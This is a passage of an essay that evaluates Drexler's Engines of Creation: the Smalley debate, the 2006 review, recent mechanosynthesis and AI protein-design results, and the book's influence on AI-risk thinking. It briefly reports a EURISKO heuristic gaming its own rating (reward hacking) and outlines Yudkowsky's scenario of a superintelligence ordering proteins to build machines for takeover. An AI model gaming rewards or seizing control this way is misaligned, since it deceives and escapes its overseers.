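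Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of four letters between Drexler and Smalley in Chemical & Engineering News. In his first letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that he had always proposed building structures by positioning reactive molecules mechanically, "not by manipulating individual atoms", and that assemblers, like enzymes, needed no "Smalley fingers".

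This is a fair description of his technical work, but *Engines of Creation* is looser. Its first chapter opens with a quotation about structuring matter "atom by atom" and later describes a machine that adds carbon atoms to a small spot. Smalley invented the many fingers, but the book could easily have given readers the idea of a machine placing single atoms.

Smalley's answer was friendly at first. He apologised for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what medium it would work in. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, copper or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".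 He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect a broken one.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, so that reactive parts met only where the designer intended. He called this machine-phase chemistry. Holding two molecules at the best angle lets them collide in that position more than a trillion times a second. For well-chosen reactions, he claimed, a machine could therefore carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches. Solution chemistry and vapour deposition already produce metals, semiconductors and diamond, and he expected positional control to combine such materials in precise arrangements.

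The magazine printed an illustration of one such reaction. A tool carries a reactive carbon fragment, held by a double bond, and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the rest. This is a specific answer to the sticky fingers problem because it gives the tool a way to release the carbon. But the reaction was a proposal, and an assembler would need many such reactions.

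Smalley made his strongest argument in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Reacting atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions, and an arm that moves in only a few can't steer them along it. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably this way. He also argued that any tool capable of such control would resemble an enzyme and need a liquid around it.

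Smalley had begun by arguing that assemblers broke a basic rule of chemistry, but he ended by doubting that there were enough usable reactions, which is a much weaker claim. Whether there are enough has to be tested by experiment, reaction by reaction, and the two men could not settle it by letter. Ribosomes work in water, so they are weak evidence about dry carbon chemistry. Smalley also inferred from Drexler's "failure to provide a working strategy" that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which doesn't follow. Steven Edwards later complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that Drexler's technical book described an arm of four million atoms without specifying which atoms or how to put them together.

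Smalley also worried about how Drexler's ideas affected the public. He had read essays by Houston schoolchildren and found that nearly half of the best thirty assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler and predicted that denying both the promise and the danger of the technology would backfire.

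### The 2006 review

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. This wasn't quite Drexler's question, because in self-assembly parts drift together and stick without a machine to place them. The committee chose to also consider manufacturing systems that build complex products with molecular precision.

The National Research Council committee concluded that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices but fails for very complex ones, because it has no way to correct errors and the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. The committee was much more cautious about Drexler's proposals. To make large objects, the machines he proposed would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost no wasted energy. Proponents had used accepted science to argue that this was achievable, but the committee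 found their technical arguments hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators, and judged that the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan".

The comparison is less of a compliment than it may sound, because Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee concluded that the attainable range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This bears directly on chapter 3's method of designing within safe limits, because the committee wasn't convinced that anyone could yet put limits on these quantities.

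In his letter, Drexler presents the committee's review as the informed judgement he had waited twenty years for. He quotes the phrase "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence" and applies it to error rates, speed and efficiency. The committee used slightly different wording, and was describing the perfection and complexity of the finished products. About error rates, speed and efficiency, it wrote only that theoretical calculations were possible but reliable predictions were not. Drexler also reports that the committee called for funding of experimental demonstrations. It wrote that funding should be "based on the ability of investigators to produce" them, which makes funding depend on what researchers can show. He leaves out the committee's remark that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could do.

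The review did help Drexler, since the committee examined molecular manufacturing and did not call it impossible. In the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, Peterson admitted that some advocates "may have wanted more". She also guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and Foresight's board, had played a big part in the review's section on molecular manufacturing.

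### Factories in place of replicators

Drexler had changed his design by then. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes desktop factories in which molecular machines are fixed in place, like robots on a production line. These machines join molecules into small blocks, which larger machines join into bigger ones. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

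In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that a manufacturing system need not move about, live off natural resources or mutate, and that nobody needs to build tiny machines that copy themselves on their own. Governments could therefore ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator without giving up the benefits. They thought weapons were a greater problem, because weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding.

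The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, announced the paper as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The headline overstates the paper's conclusion, because Drexler still held that runaway replicators were physically possible. He argued that they weren't a worry because they would be very hard to build and of little use to anyone. This is a good argument about accidents but does less to rule out a malicious builder, though in the 1986 book Drexler had also worried more about abuse than about accidents.

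The word "exponential" in the paper's title refers to factories that can build more factories, an idea Drexler had already described to Smalley. If each took five hours to make another, one could become a thousand in about two days, as long as people supplied the chemicals and power. Drexler now had whole factories copying themselves instead of microscopic machines, and a factory can't escape on the wind. But a country could still multiply its factories very quickly and use them to make weapons, so the sudden arms build-up feared in chapter 11 remains possible.

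In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) still thought that describing the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks would have been irresponsible. But in hindsight he would have chosen "a less appealingly alliterative term than 'grey goo'", and he suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have described desktop factories sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm.

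### *Engines of Creation 2.0*

The anniversary edition carries a 2006 copyright. WOWIO published it as a free e-book, and the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology classic Engines of Creation new edition* (2007) announced it that February. Besides the opening letter, it adds Feynman's 1959 talk, Drexler's advice to students on entering the field, his 1981 and 1995 papers, and his exchange with Smalley, followed by Ray Kurzweil's analysis of it. Chapter 1 keeps its 1986 wording but now has numbers that point to the notes, which addresses the complaint in *Choice* two decades later.

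In his opening letter to readers, Drexler calls the book's replicating assemblers "needlessly complex and inefficient". He promises instead that a ten-kilogram factory will make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less, for little more than the cost of the raw materials. He also adds one use that the book never mentioned, removing carbon dioxide from the air. Removing 100 parts per million would need several terawatts for ten years, or solar panels covering a square about 200 kilometres on a side.

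Drexler blames the taboo on a public misconception that began with "a misreading of Engines". He says he explained in 1986 that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and be "useful but harmless", but that popular culture turned them into bugs that would inevitably eat the world.

The 1986 text supports him on "inevitably". In Chapter 11, the words "useful but harmless" describe one way that people could build replicators, and Drexler gives several ways to keep replicators from escaping or evolving. On the same page, however, he writes that replicators could be "tougher and more voracious than any modern pests". He also introduces assemblers in that chapter as machines that can make almost anything, including more of themselves, "from common materials". Even the limited assemblers he recommends for safety include systems that grow like seeds by absorbing sunlight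 and ordinary materials. He warns that destroying all life would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements".

Readers who concluded that the book was about self-copying machines, and that such machines might consume the biosphere, had read it correctly. In 2004 Drexler said he had deliberately sketched a worst case to keep the public from ignoring the dangers. The Foresight Institute admits in its history that this scenario kept many scientists from taking his proposals seriously.

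The correction also spread slowly, even among Drexler's allies. Seven years after *Nanosystems* was published, MIT Technology Review reported Merkle's view that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms were still the most likely route. The anniversary edition did little to spread the correction. A "very quick check" by the Foresight Institute suggested that the main text had hardly changed, so new readers learn about the desktop factory in the letter, then read fifteen chapters written before Drexler thought of it.

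## Which of its predictions and ways of thinking have held up?

*Engines of Creation* predicted that nanotechnology would arrive in "ten to fifty years", which means between 1996 and 2036. By December 2026, nobody had built an assembler. AI is speeding up research enough that rapid progress in the remaining ten years is conceivable, but no laboratory is close to building a machine that could start it.

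Drexler also expected each step towards assemblers to pay for itself. The first step, protein design, did, but it made its money from medicines and laboratory tools, which companies could sell without going on to the second step.

### Protein design

Drexler wrote in 1986 that biochemists "still don't know how to design chains that will fold up" into proteins of the right shape and function. But he was hopeful, and quoted William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who wondered whether designing enzymes from scratch was ten or fifteen years away and answered, "Perhaps not that long." Protein design took closer to forty years to become routine. In 2024 David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. The other winners, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, had built an AI system that predicts how natural proteins fold.

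Designing proteins and predicting how natural ones fold turned out to be more closely related than Drexler suggested. Baker's laboratory built RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, from a program for predicting protein structures.

General-purpose AI can now do some protein design. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, language models designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19% success rate.

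Rewriting existing proteins went better. The models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound.

Drexler's hopes for protein design in chapter 1 have largely come true, though decades late. But a protein that binds to a target is still a long way from the programmable protein machine he wanted, which nobody has built.

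### Building by placement

Two 2026 papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, are probably the best evidence so far that anyone can build things a few atoms at a time, as an assembler would. Drexler's old allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle co-wrote both. The company hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and keeps most of its data private, so confirmation from another laboratory would greatly strengthen the evidence.

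Both papers use an upside-down scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally, this kind of microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a flat surface. A small current flows across the gap, and changes in the current show where the atoms are. CBN's researchers scattered tall molecules over a surface and put a flat silicon chip where the needle would usually be. Each upright molecule then works as a needle that scans the chip above it, and as a tool that can add atoms to the chip or remove them.

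Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a three-legged molecule that holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. A layer of hydrogen kept the silicon chip from reacting, so the researchers used voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chosen site. They removed the iodine cap in a similar way. Then they switched the voltage off and repeatedly brought the chip and the molecule together, taking an image after every try. Each try brought them 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.

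Eventually the carbon bonded to one of the two exposed silicon atoms. When the researchers pulled the chip back, the pair came off the tool, and its free end bonded to the other silicon atom. This happened at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero.

It worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers also placed pairs side by side and added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a four-carbon chain, with a fresh molecule used each time. The least reliable step, extending a carbon pair next to a finished chain, worked 27 times out of 32. They arranged nine pairs in an X. They identified the products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. This evidence of the exact bonding is indirect, but the images, the changes in the tool and the calculations all agree.

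Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on silicon without the hydrogen layer. The same carbon-carrying molecule left its carbon on this surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool that only removed atoms, they replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which binds the pair more strongly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Blue and colleagues attribute this to the single-atom swap, although they had also shortened the molecule's legs. They used the tool to remove about ten atoms in sequence, cutting an L shape, and could also remove a stray silicon atom left on the surface by an earlier step.

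These results refute the claim that a machine can't make chosen bonds by positioning molecules. A single tool was enough, without the many "fat fingers" Smalley thought the job would require, and it released the carbon. It also worked in a vacuum, without the enzymes or liquid he thought such control would need.

Smalley's later objection, that pushing molecules together mostly gives the wrong reaction, has held up better. On bare silicon the right reaction happened only about half the time, and the researchers had to prepare the site or change the tool to do better. They couldn't have relied on calculation alone either. For the germanium tool, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds that might break differed in strength by about 1%, and the one that usually broke was the one they had calculated to be slightly stronger. This supports the National Research Council's doubt that anyone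 could reliably predict such reactions. But the carbon-based tool supports Drexler. It worked because the designers chose a bond strong enough that its exact strength didn't matter, as chapter 3 recommends.

The experiments are still very far from the machines in the book. At 93% accuracy per placement, the chance of ten correct placements in a row is about a half, and of a hundred in a row about one in a thousand. Drexler's basic assembler has about a million atoms, so building it would require far better accuracy or constant repair. He also assumed an assembly speed of a million atoms a second. If each carbon pair took one minute to place, a billion-atom replicator would take about 950 years to build.

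Nothing in the apparatus copies itself either. Chemists make the molecular tools by ordinary synthesis, each tool delivers one carbon pair, and a large microscope does the moving. The two papers cover only a handful of reactions between carbon and silicon. The work also does not build on protein machines, Drexler's main route, although he did write that "Other paths to assemblers seem possible."

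### Hypertext

Drexler predicted in 1986 that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade, according to a reader's comment on Owen Cotton-Barratt's Effective Altruism Forum essay *How and why to read Drexler on AI*. This is probably the book's best prediction, since the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

But Web links go one way, so they don't attach refutations to bad arguments as Drexler had hoped. Comment sections partly do this. On the same forum page, under Cotton-Barratt's praise of Drexler, another reader objects that Drexler's forecasts "have gone very poorly". But someone who reads similar praise on another site won't see that objection.

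### Thinking machines came first

Drexler was much surer of assemblers than of AI. In Chapter 5 he wrote that genuine AI "will require new science", which "places it beyond firm projection", whereas people could have solid confidence in building assemblers through protein design. AI now does research, including protein design, but assemblers still don't exist.

The chapter's picture of automated engineering has held up very well. Drexler imagined an engineer typing goals into a system that refines designs, tests them and explains the alternatives. Over time, "the engineer will simply propose goals" and choose among the results. GPT-6's protein work looks much like this. To design a protein that binds to one target, IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids.

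Drexler also noticed a problem that AI developers still have, now called reward hacking. One of EURISKO's rules of thumb earned the highest possible rating by crediting itself with helping to discover every valuable idea.

Drexler was less accurate about how AI would arrive. He expected either cleverer programs in the style of EURISKO or machines that copied the brain's wiring, an approach he said "seems guaranteed to work" once molecular machines could map a brain. Instead, engineers trained large networks of much simplified artificial neurons on huge amounts of text. He was right that people could build capable AI without understanding thought, though they also did it without a map of the brain or assemblers to build the hardware. He imagined that hardware as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, but AI runs on silicon chips made with what he called bulk technology.

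Drexler thought technical AI might prove easier than social AI, but fluent conversation came first, and the same models went on to write software and design molecules. The distinction is still useful for describing what a system is for, but it doesn't separate two kinds of machine, though Drexler had allowed that one system could be both.

Drexler expected AI engineers to run experiments mainly when that was quicker or cheaper than calculating, because objects built by assemblers would behave as designed. Assemblers do not exist, so laboratory testing still matters a great deal. About nine in ten of GPT-6.2's new binding proteins failed, and only testing showed which ones.

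### Space, cell repair and cryonics

Chapter 6 cites Boeing studies that found fully reusable shuttles, flown like airliners, would cut the cost of reaching orbit "by a factor of fifty or more". Partly reusable rockets have since cut that cost a good deal, mostly through frequent flights and better management, the reasons Drexler gave. Satellites can now reach ordinary mobile phones, as he expected. A few solar sails have flown, but they went up folded inside rockets, whereas he wanted to build much lighter ones in space. Nobody mines asteroids or lives in a space settlement of the kind he described.

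No machine repairs cells molecule by molecule, and nobody has revived a person from cryonic storage. Both predictions depended on assemblers, so counting them as separate failures would be unfair.

### Races, defences and gray goo

Drexler also applied his case against local bans to AI research, which he thought only an immensely powerful world state could stop. The competition he predicted is real, but it is harder to say whether a ban would fail, because no leading country has tried one.

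Nanotechnology fits Drexler's argument about races less well. The United States kept molecular manufacturing out of its main nanotechnology programme for years, which by his reasoning should have let a rival get ahead, but no rival has built an assembler. It seems a technology can stall without any ban if the next step is expensive and yields nothing to sell, and his argument doesn't really allow for that.

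Drexler's advice to prepare defences before the threat arrives remains untested for replicators, because none exist. It has been easier to apply to AI. In chapter 5 he suggests that AI systems "could even help us control AI itself", and the field now called AI control includes work on using some AI systems to check others.

Gray goo has become a marginal concern. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's survival, listed ways humanity might go extinct in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, roughly in order of likelihood. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, citing *Engines of Creation*, and accidental gray goo several places lower. Drexler had also worried more about misuse than accidents in the book. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth on Bostrom's list, and in 2014 he published a book about superintelligence.

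### The book's influence on thinking about AI

*Engines of Creation* warned in 1986 that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence". Some of the people who later made that warning famous knew Drexler's work well. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes a 1990s online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts whose prominent members included Drexler, Minsky, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and reports that by 1996 the group had already covered a surprising amount of today's debate about AI and existential risk. Their shared membership shows that these people were in contact, but not who persuaded whom.

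Yudkowsky's writing is better evidence. In 1999 he thought there was a more than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015, and that by default it would kill everyone. He has since admitted that the estimate was badly off. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he treats AI as the main danger, but nanotechnology is still the weapon it uses. He imagines a superintelligence that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets someone to mix the resulting proteins. These form a crude first factory, which builds tougher machines. Chapter 1 of *Engines of Creation* describes the same route, with biochemists in the AI's role.

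Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task, and that AI could speed up AI research without any single machine rewriting itself. This develops the 1986 idea of AI as a design tool. In more recent essays, he argues that people expect an intelligent machine to want to survive because every intelligence they have known came from evolution, which favoured creatures that preserved themselves. The 1986 book is less consistent about this, since it also describes AI systems that might push people aside.

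Cotton-Barratt says that two of his articles, one on AI takeoff and nuclear war and one on what agency consists of, came out of thinking about Drexler's ideas, although he had also talked to Drexler. A commenter says that one of Drexler's recent essays changed their view of AI risk more than anything else since ChatGPT appeared. These are examples of the influence of Drexler's later work, and only indirectly of the book. Cotton-Barratt also lists questions that Drexler says little about, including what happens when people want AI agents that pursue goals, which matters more now that companies sell such agents.

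### Does a bad record discredit the method?

A commenter on the forum criticizes forecasts Drexler made in 1995, when he and six other Extropians gave dates for future technologies. According to the commenter, Drexler came last of the seven when the forecasts were later scored. Drexler had expected assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of people in cryonic storage by 2026. The commenter asks why anyone should trust his views on AI after that.

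In another prediction, published in *Wired* in 1993 and collected by Elon University, Drexler expected devices to shrink to molecular size around 2015, so that "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". A good phone in 2015 had roughly the computing power of a few 1993 supercomputers.

These dates count against Drexler as a forecaster, although none of them is in *Engines of Creation*, which allowed until 2036. The 1995 comparison is especially awkward because the other six were enthusiasts too, so the group's optimism can't explain why he came last.

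His defenders reply that he now rarely gives dates, and that people should read him to learn what is possible. Cotton-Barratt adds that the 1995 forecasts could quite plausibly come true within the next thirty years, in which case Drexler's timing would have been off by only a factor of two. The critic was confident that no more than one of them would come true in that time.

The book separates what is possible from when it will happen, and the CBN experiments count in favour of its claims about what is possible. But a claim that something is possible can't fail just because nobody has built it yet, so defending Drexler on possibility alone would protect him from almost any disappointment. The book's advice on who should lead, how fast to move and what to defend against also depended on predictions that assemblers would arrive through a race, and early enough to build the fastest AI. So far,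 those predictions have been wrong.
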